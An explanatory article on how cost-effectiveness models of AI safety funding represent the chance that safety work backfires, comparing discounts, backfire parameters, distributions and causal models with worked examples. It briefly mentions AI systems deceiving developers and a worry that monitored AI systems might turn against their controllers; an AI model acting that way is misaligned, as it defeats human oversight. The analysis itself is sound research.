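# How cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work represent the chance of doing harm

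## What backfire means in a cost-effectiveness model

A cost-effectiveness model estimates how much good a project does for the money it costs. Funders in global health have long used these models to choose between charities. More recently, researchers have built them for AI safety, the work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. This work includes technical research, advocacy for laws and treaties, and safety jobs at companies that develop AI. It backfires when it makes a catastrophe more likely than if the work had not been done. This could happen if a new training technique makes AI systems more powerful sooner, or if a clumsy campaign turns a political party against regulation.

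### The basic model

In its simplest form the model is one line:

cost-effectiveness = (reduction in catastrophe risk × value at stake) ÷ cost

Suppose a project costs $10 million and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4.99%. With eight billion people at stake, the project saves 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives, or 80 lives per $1,000. This figure is an expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 10 people saved, although the actual number will be either 1,000 or none.

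The hundredth of a percentage point in this example is one basis point, the usual unit for changes in catastrophe risk. Funders can put a price on it. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers for that price, which limits what else is worth funding. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so a project that eliminated this risk would be worth only 1% of the price of a basis point.

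Modellers measure the value at stake in different ways. A 2023 model for comparing charitable causes, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost. If each person has 40 years left, the example comes to 3,200 DALYs per $1,000. The economist Charles Jones uses dollars in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), starting from the $10 million per life that US policymakers use, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) adds future generations, discounted for the chance that something other than AI wipes them out first, and arrives at about 90 billion people. These choices greatly change the size of the result but not its sign, because counting a larger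 future multiplies the estimated benefit or harm of a project by the same factor.

A model must measure the reduction in risk against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project. If an equally good candidate would have taken the same job, the person who took it changed nothing. Hazem's calculator multiplies the effect of a new safety researcher's work by 30%, so a reduction of one basis point becomes 0.3. The 30% is a guess, and Hazem stopped vouching for the calculator's numbers after a forecaster found two errors in them, but its structure is still a clear example of the simple model. The model must discount harm in the same way, because a discovery that speeds up AI development does less damage if another laboratory would have published it a month later.

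All of these inputs are uncertain, and the standard way to carry that uncertainty through to the result is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the result many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. Rethink Priorities uses 150,000 draws. Its tool also draws the project's outcome at random. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, it fails in about 30% of the runs, and the value in those runs is zero or negative. A modeller could instead take 30% off every result. When failure means zero value, both methods give the same average, but taking 30% off every result doesn't show how often the money achieves nothing.

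### No effect, waste, side effects and backfire

Arguments about harm often conflate four things that belong in different places in the model. A project may have no effect, so that the chance of catastrophe is 5% with it and 5% without it. The money is still spent, and the wasted cost is whatever it would have bought elsewhere. Hazem assumes that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for $4,000, so wasting $10 million means 2,500 lives not saved. That loss is serious but much smaller than the loss from a backfire. A project that raised catastrophe risk by one basis point would cause 800,000 deaths in expectation, 320 times as many.

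Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubts that work with no effect is common. In a comment on Hazem's post, he argued that even nonsense research does harm because it is a distraction and takes up attention. A paper that nobody reads probably takes up little attention, but the point is fair for work that attracts funding and followers. Some of what a modeller would enter as "no effect" may therefore be a small backfire.

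A project can have a harmful side effect without backfiring. Suppose a project in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, makes deception by AI systems easier to catch and so removes three basis points of risk. Its findings also help engineers build stronger systems, which adds one. Risk still falls by two basis points, so the project has not backfired. A project backfires only if it adds more risk than it removes, as this one would have if it had removed one basis point and added three. When McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 experts whether their favoured research could speed up AI capabilities, many objected to the question on roughly these grounds, because all useful safety research can do so to some extent. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, thought that work which greatly improves understanding and control is worth doing even if it accelerates progress.

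This distinction determines whether the modeller needs to subtract the side effect. If the estimated benefit is two basis points with the side effect already subtracted, subtracting it again counts it twice. If the estimate is three basis points before the side effect is subtracted, leaving it out makes the project look 50% better than it is.

A project that might backfire can still reduce risk on average. For example, one with a 90% chance of lowering risk by two basis points and a 10% chance of raising it by two lowers it by 1.6 basis points on average.

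### Raising a probability and causing a catastrophe

A project that backfires almost never causes a catastrophe. If 10,000 copies of the world each had a 5% risk of catastrophe, about 500 would end in one. A project that raised the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would bring the total to about 501, so it would cause the catastrophe in only one of the 10,000 worlds. A 30% chance of backfire therefore means a 30% chance of making catastrophe slightly more likely, not a 30% chance of causing one.

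Rethink Priorities' simulation distinguishes a project that backfires from one that has no effect. In most runs the project makes no difference, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have occurred. If a project were certain to raise the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), about 15 of 150,000 runs would contain the extra catastrophe. This rarity is one reason the team found that the average result for projects against existential risk, once it allowed for a long future, swung between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 runs to the next. The average settled only after billions of runs. People who fund or do the work see only one outcome, so a funder can back a harmful project, see no catastrophe, and learn almost nothing about whether the project was harmful.

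### Routes to harm

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) collects the downside risks that Schmied takes seriously across the whole field. The earlier *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) deals more narrowly with alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Together, these two sources and McLean's interviewees describe six main routes to harm.

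Capabilities spillover occurs when safety work helps make AI systems more powerful, or helps them become more powerful sooner. It is mostly a risk of research and laboratory work. An AI system that does what its developer wants is a more useful product, so it attracts money and interest. Guest and colleagues put this problem first when ordering problems by expected harm, though they noted that their ranking was not rigorous.

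Race effects, in which developers or states cut back on safety to get ahead, come mainly from work inside AI companies and support for them. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the existence of these three companies was probably bad. Advocacy can also have a race effect. Another interviewee, Ben Cottier, conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let reckless ones take the lead.

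Polarization is a danger for advocacy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, said in an October 2025 interview that whatever one tries to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the exact opposite (excerpted in the forum post *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*). Global health has fewer such opponents. The campaigner Holly Elmore told McLean that a partisan split was a real risk but that the benefits of reaching the public outweighed it.

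Research and laboratory work, especially safety tests, can do harm through false reassurance. If a test makes a system look safer than it is, companies and governments may skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, the "dangerous valley", which can arise even when nobody is misled. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so its developer keeps it locked away. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 5%. The developer, who would collect the profits and bear only a small share of the damage, now releases it, and the public's risk from that system rises from zero to 5%. The researcher Wei Dai, also excerpted in *Quotes*, similarly argues that solving the safety problems executives and officials can easily see has low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems they cannot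 see. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* goes further, arguing that safety measures do more harm than good if AI systems will inevitably fail, if more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and if safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. This conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, which safety researchers are trying to make false.

Concentration of power is mainly a risk of advocacy, because rules that leave only a few developers are easier to enforce but also put a few people in charge of a very powerful technology. Research can contribute too, because a system that reliably obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to seize power. A model includes this harm only if the modeller's definition of catastrophe covers it. If a licensing law lowers the risk of extinction by two basis points but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by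 three, it will appear to be a clear success in a model that counts only extinction.

Conflict with AI systems, the most speculative of the six, applies to laboratory work, particularly methods that restrict and monitor AI systems in case they are hostile. Schmied worries that such treatment could make a system with humanlike patterns of behaviour turn against the people controlling it.

Some entries on Schmied's list do not fit the basic formula. One is that a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI. Another is that future AI systems may have interests that count morally, in which case preventing human extinction is worth less than it seems. Both change the value at stake rather than the probability of catastrophe, so a modeller who has fixed that value in advance cannot represent them.

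### Leaving harm out

If a cost-effectiveness model includes only two outcomes, success and no effect, their probabilities add up to 100% and the probability of harm is zero. Few people in the field would defend that number if asked, and modellers mostly arrive at it without noticing.

Hazem's calculator leaves out the possibility that safety research does net harm. A commenter, Michael Dickens, called this the biggest thing missing from it and suggested that much past research had made AI easier to commercialise. Hazem replied that the idea was new to them, and floated a one-in-ten chance that safety work raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That change alone would cut the expected benefit by a fifth. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, also a rough calculation, leaves out harm too. Its central estimate gives the field a 50% chance of reducing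 extinction risk by 5% and a 50% chance of no effect. In the comments, its author expected some people's work to be net negative, but added that everyone seems to disagree on whose. That disagreement is a good reason to put a probability of harm in the model, since funders could just drop the harmful projects if people agreed on which they were.

Jones defines extinction risk as a decreasing function of spending, so the model cannot represent backfire. With the baseline figures, the risk is 1% if society spends nothing and approaches 0.5% as spending grows without limit. Jones also runs Monte Carlo simulations, in which the effectiveness of spending varies at random from zero upwards, and finds that the best level of spending averages more than 8% of GDP. These simulations also exclude harm, because the worst possible draw is spending that achieves nothing. Leaving out harm may be a reasonable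 simplification when estimating how much a whole society should spend on reducing the risk, but it is a poor one for a funder choosing between particular projects, some of which may do damage.

A model can calculate expected value without a separate entry for harm if its benefit figure is already net of harm. This requires whoever set the figure to have considered harm at the time. Hazem, whose default was a 5% cut in risk for each doubling of research effort, had not considered it until Dickens brought it up. A funder who is averse to making things worse also needs to know how likely that is, which a single net figure doesn't show.

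## Choosing a mathematical form for possible harm

The one-line model has no obvious way to represent a project that raises risk. Modellers can represent such a project by taking a percentage off the benefit, using separate numbers for good and bad outcomes, using a single distribution that extends below zero, or building a causal model that estimates the benefits and harms of each route.

A hypothetical project shows how these forms differ. A nonprofit asks for $10 million to build tests that catch AI systems deceiving their developers. There is a 50% chance that developers adopt the tests, and if they don't, nothing changes. If they do and all goes well, catastrophe risk falls by four basis points. A modeller who ignores the chance of backfire would value the project at 0.5 × 4 = 2 basis points.

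### A flat discount

The simplest repair is to shrink the benefit by a fixed percentage, d:

expected effect = expected benefit × (1 − d)

A 50% discount reduces the value of the tests from 2 basis points to 1. A single percentage is easy to understand and dispute, and it works well enough when the harm is sure to be small compared with the benefit.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, used a discount of this kind for one harm. They compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, such as mushrooms, which people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The harm is moral hazard, because governments that know about a backup food supply may fear nuclear war less and keep larger arsenals. The team estimated its size from the opposite case in the Cold War, when fear of nuclear war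 grew and arsenals shrank. Once scientists predicted that a nuclear war would cause a global winter, the expected death toll rose from hundreds of millions to billions, or by roughly 1,000%. Arsenals shrank by about 20%, which the team took to mean about 10% less damage. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives 0.01, so they put the loss in effectiveness at about 1%. One version of their model uses an average loss of 4%, to allow for errors in this reasoning. The other uses 0.4%, because the Soviet Union was also cutting its arsenal for lack of money.

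The 1% figure depends on the direction of the calculation. Resilient foods would bring expectations back down from billions of deaths to hundreds of millions, a fall of about 90%. Undoing a 10% cut in damage means a rise of 11%, so the ratio is 0.12 rather than 0.01. Even a 12% loss would leave most of the benefit. The form of the discount matters more here than its size, because a discount between 0 and 100% can at worst reduce the benefit to zero. It could not represent a backup food supply that encouraged war so much that it caused more deaths than it prevented.

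A popular method ranks problems by multiplying their scale, solvability and neglectedness. It has the same limitation, because none of the three factors is ever negative. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post, proposes adding a factor for uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms. A flat discount is a poor way to do this, because taking 30% off the estimated value of every AI safety project leaves the projects in the same order. The discount matters only when a funder compares them with something else, such as malaria nets.

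### Separate backfire parameters

The next form splits the project's future into three outcomes. The project has some effect with probability p, the probability of any effect. If it has one, the effect is good with probability q, the probability of a good effect, and risk falls by B. Otherwise the project backfires and risk rises by r × B, where r is the relative harm: the size of the increase divided by the size of the reduction. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

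expected effect = p × q × B − p × (1 − q) × r × B

which simplifies to

expected effect = p × B × [q − (1 − q) × r]

Suppose the tests have a 75% chance of doing good if developers take them up, and a backfire would raise risk by as much as a success would lower it. Then p is 50%, q is 75%, B is four basis points and r is 1. The tests have a 37.5% chance of lowering risk by four basis points, which adds 1.5 basis points to the expected reduction, and a 12.5% chance of raising it by four, which subtracts 0.5. The expected reduction is 1 basis point, the same as with the 50% discount.

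People easily misread r. Its default value in Rethink Priorities' tool is 30%, and a commenter on *Assessment of AI safety agendas* clarified that this means 30% of the benefit, not a 30% rise in the chance of extinction. For the tests, the rise would be 1.2 basis points.

The two forms give the same average when d = (1 − q) × (1 + r), which for the tests is 0.25 × 2 = 50%. If q were 70% and r were 3, neither of which is an outlandish guess, the matching discount would be 0.3 × 4 = 120%. Few people would think of entering a discount above 100%, so a flat discount is likely to leave out such cases.

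#### The break-even point

The expected effect is zero when the good and bad outcomes cancel. As long as p and B are above zero, this happens when the bracket is zero:

q = (1 − q) × r

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives q = r − qr. Moving qr to the left gives q × (1 + r) = r, and so

q = r / (1 + r)

Solving the same equation for r instead gives

r = q / (1 − q)

which is simply the odds of a good effect. A project with a 75% chance of doing good, if it does anything, has odds of three to one, so it breaks even when a backfire is three times as large as a success.

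| Relative harm (r) | Break-even probability of a good effect (q) | Expected reduction from the tests, with q at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 1.35 basis points |
| 1 | 50% | 1 basis point |
| 3 | 75% | 0 |

Neither p nor B appears in the break-even formulas, so disagreements about whether developers will take up the tests, or how much the tests would then achieve, affect only the estimate of how good or bad the project is. Whether it is good or bad on average depends on q and r.

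Breaking even is also a low bar, since a funder could spend the money on other things. If $10 million must buy at least half a basis point and r is 1, the tests need a q of 62.5%, rather than the 50% needed to break even.

When r is uncertain, the modeller should use its mean, which can be far from its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a backfire would be 0.3 times as large as a success and a 10% chance that it would be ten times as large. The most likely value of r is 0.3, which gives a break-even q of 23%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.27, which gives a break-even q of 56%. A project with a 40% chance of a good effect would look worthwhile if the modeller used the most likely value, but its expected effect is negative.

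The main advantage of separate parameters is that each has a plain meaning, so a critic can accept one and dispute another. But q and r combine every route to harm into two numbers. Setting q at 75% doesn't specify whether the other 25% stands for capabilities spillover, false reassurance or a political backlash, and it is hard to find evidence for a number that covers all three. The simple version also assumes that every success is the same size and every failure is the same size, whereas real projects can do a little harm or a lot.

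### One two-sided distribution

A two-sided distribution is a single curve that spreads probability over negative and positive effects of every size. Its mean is the expected effect, and the area under the curve to the left of zero is the chance of harm.

Many modellers start from the lognormal distribution, which rules out harm. A lognormal variable is e^Y, where e is about 2.718 and Y follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Y can be negative, but e^Y is always positive. If Y is −10, e^Y is about 0.00005. Multiplying many positive factors together tends to produce a lognormal, and cost-effectiveness models consist largely of such multiplication. Denkenberger and colleagues generally chose lognormals for quantities that could not be negative, ranged widely and had no upper limit. That description fits the cost of a research programme but not the net effect of a safety project, which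 can be negative. A modeller who gives the net effect a lognormal distribution, however wide, has assumed that the project can't backfire.

A normal distribution can go below zero, and it is convenient for modellers who ask experts for ranges. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the effect of the tests lies between raising risk by 3.4 basis points and lowering it by 5.4. A normal distribution with a mean reduction of 1 basis point and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.65 fits that range. It has the same mean and spread as the three-outcome version, but it puts the chance of harm at 35% instead of 12.5%. The main reason is that a smooth curve gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero, so the 50% chance that developers ignore the tests is spread across small benefits and small harms. Increases in risk of less than half a basis point make up about a fifth of the 35%.

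A mixture with a spike at zero solves this problem. The modeller assigns a 50% probability to no effect and spreads the rest over a normal distribution with a mean reduction of 2 basis points and a standard deviation of 3. The overall mean is still 1 basis point, and the chance of harm falls to 13%.

The choice of curve still affects how large harms are relative to benefits. In this mixture, the good outcomes average 3.3 basis points and the bad ones 1.8, so relative harm is about 0.55, although the modeller never chose that number. A normal distribution centred above zero always makes harms smaller, on average, than benefits, so it is the wrong shape for a project that usually helps a little and occasionally does great damage. Many people think of safety work that might set off a race in this way.

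A skewed distribution can describe such a project. One example is the largest possible benefit, 4 basis points, minus a lognormal variable with a mean of 3, which again gives a mean of 1 basis point. If the lognormal's underlying normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the median result is a reduction of 2.2 basis points, the chance of harm is 22%, and there is a 1% chance that the project raises risk by 14.6 basis points or more. The mean now depends heavily on rare disasters, and leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes would raise it to about 1.7 basis points. Rethink Priorities noticed something similar in its model, where results too rare and extreme to fit on the charts could account for a large share of the expected value.

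Nobody has data showing which of these curves is right for a safety project. Rethink Priorities concedes that a modeller who is truly ignorant may replace that ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary distribution, and then feel falsely confident of having dealt with it. This danger is greater for harm than for benefit, because the chance of harm depends on the part of the curve that experts usually have least to say about.

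### Subtracting estimated harm from estimated benefit

A causal model starts from the ways in which a project could do good or harm. The modeller estimates each one and subtracts the harms:

expected effect = expected benefit − expected harm

The expected harm from each route is the route's probability, times the size of the damage, times the share of the damage that would not have happened anyway. The last factor accounts for replaceability, the degree to which others would soon have produced the same result.

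Suppose developers take up the tests, and catching deception lowers risk by four basis points before side effects. Building the tests also teaches engineers how to make stronger systems, which brings dangerous AI forward by two months. Each lost month of preparation adds one basis point of risk, and there is a 50% chance that others would have made the same discoveries just as soon, so this spillover adds an expected 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 basis point. Finally, there is a 10% chance that a developer releases a dangerous system because it passed the tests, which would add ten basis points, or one on average. The net reduction is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 basis points, and with a 50% chance of uptake, the expected reduction is again 1 basis point.

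With this form, researchers can look for evidence on how often laboratories rediscover each other's results, which is easier than looking for evidence on q. They can also use it to improve the project. If the nonprofit prevented the spillover by keeping its technical findings private, the expected effect would rise from 1 to 1.5 basis points.

Subtracting one average from another doesn't show how often the project does harm. With the spillover fixed at its average, the tests raise risk only if they clear the dangerous system, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. Risk then rises by a large amount, 10 + 1 − 4 = 7 basis points. To show both the chance and the size of this harm, the modeller has to simulate the false clearance as an event that either happens or doesn't.

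Some harms don't fit a simple subtraction, because the same work changes two things that multiply. The "dangerous valley" is one example, and *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes much the same problem: research that makes a system safer can also lead its developer to release it while it is still far too dangerous. The total risk is

risk = probability of release × risk if released

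If research cuts the chance that a released system causes harm from 20% to 10% but raises the probability of release from 10% to 30%, the overall risk rises from 2% to 3%. Research that halves the danger of a release increases the overall risk if it more than doubles the probability of release. A modeller who held that probability fixed would count this research as a clear success. The argument is weaker if a less careful competitor would soon release a similar system anyway, because the research then has little effect on whether the world faces the danger.

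The main weakness of a causal model is that it assigns zero effect to any route the modeller forgets. Rethink Priorities warns that a model will be too optimistic if it omits considerations that could lower a project's value. Modellers probably omit harms more often than benefits, because a project's designers have already explained to funders in detail how it should work, while its harms are side effects that nobody planned.

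### Counting the same harm twice

The more places a model has for entering harm, the easier it is to count the same harm twice. If the four basis points in the causal model were already net of spillover, only the false clearance should be subtracted. The expected effect would then be 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 basis points, and the model's answer of 1, which subtracts spillover again, would be a third too low.

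When a model has separate backfire parameters, the mistake is usually in the value of B, which should be the size of the reduction *if the effect is good*. An expert who is asked how much the tests would change risk if developers took them up may instead average over good and bad outcomes. With the numbers above, that average is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 basis points. If the modeller enters 2 as B, the formula applies the chance of backfire a second time and gives 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 basis points, half the correct figure. Estimates based on past projects can lead to the same mistake, because they include the projects that went badly.

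A modeller can also double-count harm at the end, by taking a further 30% off the result "for downside risk" when q and r already cover it. The opposite error is just as possible in a team. Whoever estimates the benefit may assume that a colleague will account for spillover, while the colleague assumes that the benefit is already net of it, so the model leaves it out.

The modeller can catch most of these errors by asking whoever supplied the benefit figure whether it would change if there were no spillover. If it would, the figure is already net of spillover.

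### Same average, different chances of harm

The versions of the invented project all have an expected effect of 1 basis point, but they give very different answers about harm.

| Form | Chance that the tests raise risk | Increase in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flat discount | 0% | none |
| Separate backfire parameters | 12.5% | 4 basis points |
| Normal distribution | 35% | at least 5.2 |
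| Normal distribution with a spike at zero | 13% | at least 4.2 |
| Skewed distribution | 22% | at least 14.6 |
| Causal model | 5% | 7 basis points |

A funder who cares only about expected value would treat all six versions as equally good. A funder who refuses any project with more than a 20% chance of making things worse would reject the normal and skewed versions and accept the rest. A funder who worries most about large harms might prefer the normal distribution, which has a 35% chance of mostly modest harm, to the causal model, which has a 5% chance of serious harm. If the modeller chose the form out of habit, these decisions depend on that habit rather than on anything known about the tests.

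Separate backfire parameters are probably the best starting point, because people can understand and dispute each number without knowing statistics. A causal model is then a good way to set those numbers. In the example, the tests lower risk by three basis points in 90% of the cases where developers take them up, and raise it by seven in the other 10%, so B is 3, q is 90% and r is 7/3, or about 2.3. With these values, the formula again gives 1 basis point, but the modeller can now explain where q and r came from. A smooth distribution is more useful for describing uncertainty about the size of each effect than for describing the whole project at once.

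### Models with little or no room for harm

Denkenberger and colleagues included a moral hazard term for resilient foods but no harm term for AI safety. For AI, they start with the chance of a catastrophe, estimate what share of it a doubling of safety work would avert (3% on average), divide this among about 500 future researchers, and compare the result with the cost of a researcher's career, about $6 million. The input closest to a harm is the number of researchers who eventually enter the field for each one added now. Its low end is 0.75, so in the model a new recruit can deter the equivalent of a quarter of another researcher but can't make AI more dangerous. The high end of the result is about 500 times the low end, but this range covers only uncertainty about how much good the work does.

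The team called comparing only the benefits a defensible simplification, because they thought net harm unlikely and saw no obvious reason why either AI safety or resilient foods should be more prone to it. The simplification works if the bracket [q − (1 − q) × r] in the backfire formula has the same positive value for both kinds of work, since it then cancels when one divides their cost-effectiveness. But AI safety research can make AI more powerful, and research on growing mushrooms in the dark has no obvious equivalent. If the bracket were 0.25 for AI safety and 0.5 for resilient foods, the advantage of resilient foods would double. Leaving out harm therefore probably doesn't threaten the team's main conclusion that additional money is better spent on resilient foods. It matters more for their separate estimate that AI safety saves a life for between $16 and $12,000, because the bracket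 doesn't cancel there.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, uses a model that doesn't measure catastrophe risk. It estimates the value of programmes that draw people into safety research, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) explains how it works. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year: a year's work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with inputs designed to trick them. For each participant, the model multiplies the person's ability and the weight of their role by

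research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

added up over a career of up to 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

The formula could represent harm through relevance, the value of a line of research compared with adversarial robustness. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system, has a weight of 10, and research on making AI systems averse to seeking power has a weight of 100. The formula allows a negative weight for research that makes AI more dangerous, but the published examples don't use one. Work of "limited relevance to AI safety" gets a weight of zero. A programme can still score below zero if it draws people from more relevant to less relevant research, but that score reflects a loss of useful work, not an increase in danger.

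A few negative weights could change the results considerably, because the programmes shift research only slightly. Before one $65,000 contest on detecting trojans, the research of the participating scientists, professors and PhD students had an average relevance of 5.05. In the model, the contest moves 2% of their later research towards trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. If the contest also moved 1% of their research into work with a weight of −5, the lasting gain would vanish.

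Negative weights could raise or lower a programme's estimated value. If work on making AI more powerful had a weight of −1 instead of zero, a programme would earn extra credit for every researcher it drew away from such work. It would also lose credit for every student who learned machine learning on a safety course and then took a job building more powerful systems. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which applies the same model to undergraduates and high-school students, allows for some of them leaving highly relevant research after their PhDs. In its worked examples, those who move to work of limited relevance count as zero, whatever that work is.

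The Center for AI Safety tries to avoid spillover in its own research. According to its *CAIS AI Safety Research* page, it does not pursue research that makes a system safer only by making it more capable in general. This rule is sensible for its own staff, but it doesn't bind the outside researchers and students in these programmes, whose research is what the model counts.

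## Setting separate backfire parameters in cross-cause tools

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, a web tool that Rethink Priorities released in 2023, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For an AI safety project, users either set separate backfire parameters (the probability of any effect, the probability of a good effect and the relative harm) or accept the defaults. In 2026 the organisation launched a second model, which guides real donations. In that model, the modellers estimate the harm and users choose only how much it should count.

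### How the 2023 model simulates a project

In outline, a single run for a project against existential risk has five steps:

1. The computer draws a value for each uncertain input, including the project's cost, the yearly risk of extinction and the amount by which a success would lower that risk.
2. It draws whether the project has any effect.
3. If there is an effect, it draws the direction. A good effect lowers the risk by the amount from step 1, and a bad effect raises it by that amount times the relative harm.
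4. It draws whether a catastrophe strikes in the coming decades, both with the project and without it.
5. If the project made a difference, it counts the years of human life gained or lost, by default over the next thousand years, and compares them with the cost.

Lowering the risk of catastrophe makes no difference in a run where none would have happened, or where one happens anyway. In one user's results for a large AI project, more than 99.6% of runs showed no difference, although the chance of no effect in step 2 was only 97.3%.

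This structure limits the harms the model can represent. A project's influence on yearly risk fades after a few decades, so a backfire can't leave the world permanently more dangerous. The model includes extinctions and smaller catastrophes, but it has no category for outcomes as bad as extinction that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

Rethink Priorities chose to simulate failure and harm, rather than discount the benefit, because it was also studying risk-averse funders. In the same user's results, the large AI project averted an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000. Under some weightings for risk aversion the figure fell as low as −56, whereas a discounted benefit would have stayed positive under all of them.

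The developers also wanted flexibility because they expected to keep changing their model. An exact formula is faster and avoids the random noise that makes the model's long-run averages unstable, but it can stop working when the model changes. A modeller can calculate the expected effect directly and use simulation for the spread.

### The defaults for a large AI project

The tool has a template for an "AI misalignment megaproject" with a budget of at least $8 billion. Users reported these defaults:

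- a 97.3% chance of no effect
- if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad
- a relative harm of 30%

The probability of any effect is therefore 2.7%. The chance of a good effect is 2.7% × 70% = 1.89%, and the chance of a backfire is 2.7% × 30% = 0.81%.

Suppose a success would lower catastrophe risk by 100 basis points (one percentage point) and a backfire would raise it by 30. The expected benefit is then 1.89% of 100, or 1.89 basis points, and the expected harm is 0.81% of 30, or 0.24 basis points. Backfire therefore removes 13% of the expected benefit. Like the break-even point, this share doesn't depend on the size of a success or on the chance of no effect.

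| Relative harm | Expected harm (basis points) | Net reduction in risk (basis points) | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 0.24 | 1.65 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 43% |
| 2.33 (break-even) | 1.89 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.43 | −0.54 | 129% |

A 30% chance that any effect is harmful matters much less when the relative harm is this low, because the work breaks even with only a 23% probability of a good effect.

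A low relative harm is easiest to defend for someone who already expects a catastrophe. If the risk is 90%, a project could in principle lower it by 90 percentage points but raise it by only ten. If the risk is 5%, a project could lower it by at most five points but raise it by up to 95. Most projects come nowhere near these limits, so this argument gives little support to a default of 0.3.

In its own account of the model, Rethink Priorities says only that the default chance of AI work raising risk is "nontrivial", which is less specific than the numbers users report. Those numbers may be placeholders. The templates for a portfolio of biosecurity projects and for a nanotechnology project also use a 70% chance that any effect is good, and it would be a coincidence if all three kinds of work had the same odds of doing harm.

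The effect sizes also need checking. The template for a small AI project describes a success as cutting "absolute" risk by a factor of between 0.000001 and 0.000055. As an absolute change, the upper figure is about half a basis point. But the team also writes that it measures effectiveness as a proportional cut in yearly risk. In that case, with a starting risk of 5%, the absolute cut would be only a twentieth as large. This ambiguity greatly affects any comparison with malaria nets, though it doesn't affect the 13%.

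### Objections to the defaults

One user found it hard to believe that $8 billion or more would buy only a 3% chance of success. The 3% is probably the 2.7% chance of any effect, rounded up, in which case the chance of success is even lower. A developer replied that money alone may achieve little, because no amount will solve the technical problems if they are very hard, and somebody will solve them anyway if they are easy. The developer added that even when money can produce a solution, getting companies and governments to adopt it looks extremely difficult.

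The developer conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, for better or worse. That would mean a higher probability of having any effect and a lower probability that the effect is good. If these were 20% and 55%, the project would have an 11% chance of lowering risk by 100 basis points and a 9% chance of raising it by 30, for an expected reduction of 8.3 basis points. A funder could reasonably see this as better or worse than the result with the defaults, because the expected reduction is five times as large, but the chance of backfire is 11 times as high and the break-even relative harm falls from 2.33 to 1.22.

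Another user noticed that the large AI project was more likely to have no effect than the small one. The user expected the reverse, because more money should raise both the chance of success and the chance of backfire. The developers agreed and said they would probably update the templates. The objection applies to many models, because modelers can easily increase a project's budget and benefits but forget to increase the attention it attracts.

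A more technical objection was that almost no project has an effect of exactly zero. The user proposed dividing the 97.3% chance of no effect between good and bad effects, and shrinking the effects to keep the same average. The large AI project would then have a 70% chance of lowering risk by 2.7 basis points and a 30% chance of raising it by 0.81. The expected reduction is still 1.65 basis points, but the chance of raising risk goes from under 1% to 30%.

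The developers kept the zero, partly because large numbers of identical results speed up the computation. They use "no effect" to mean that the project neither averted nor caused a disaster, even if it slightly changed the odds. Both versions would produce the same number of extra catastrophes in the simulation, since a 30% chance of adding 0.81 basis points has the same expected result as a 0.81% chance of adding 30. The choice matters for a funder who sets a limit on the chance of doing harm, because such a limit means little unless the funder also says how large an increase in risk counts.

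The same user wanted harms to have a differently shaped distribution from benefits. The developers agreed that this would be more realistic but doubted that it would change much. They are right about the expected effect, because how often a project causes a catastrophe depends only on the average increase in risk. But the relative harm must then be an average that includes rare disasters. In the earlier example with a small chance of a very large backfire, that average was 1.27. Using it instead of 0.3 would increase the share of benefit lost from 13% to 54%.

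The broadest complaint was that people would treat the defaults as recommendations. One user thought the team underestimated this danger, particularly among the people it most wanted to influence. Another concluded that the defaults for existential risk should be trusted very little, because a project against natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects. A developer agreed. The team had meant to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion, but it couldn't reach a consensus, and its members' best guesses did not always come from a systematic process.

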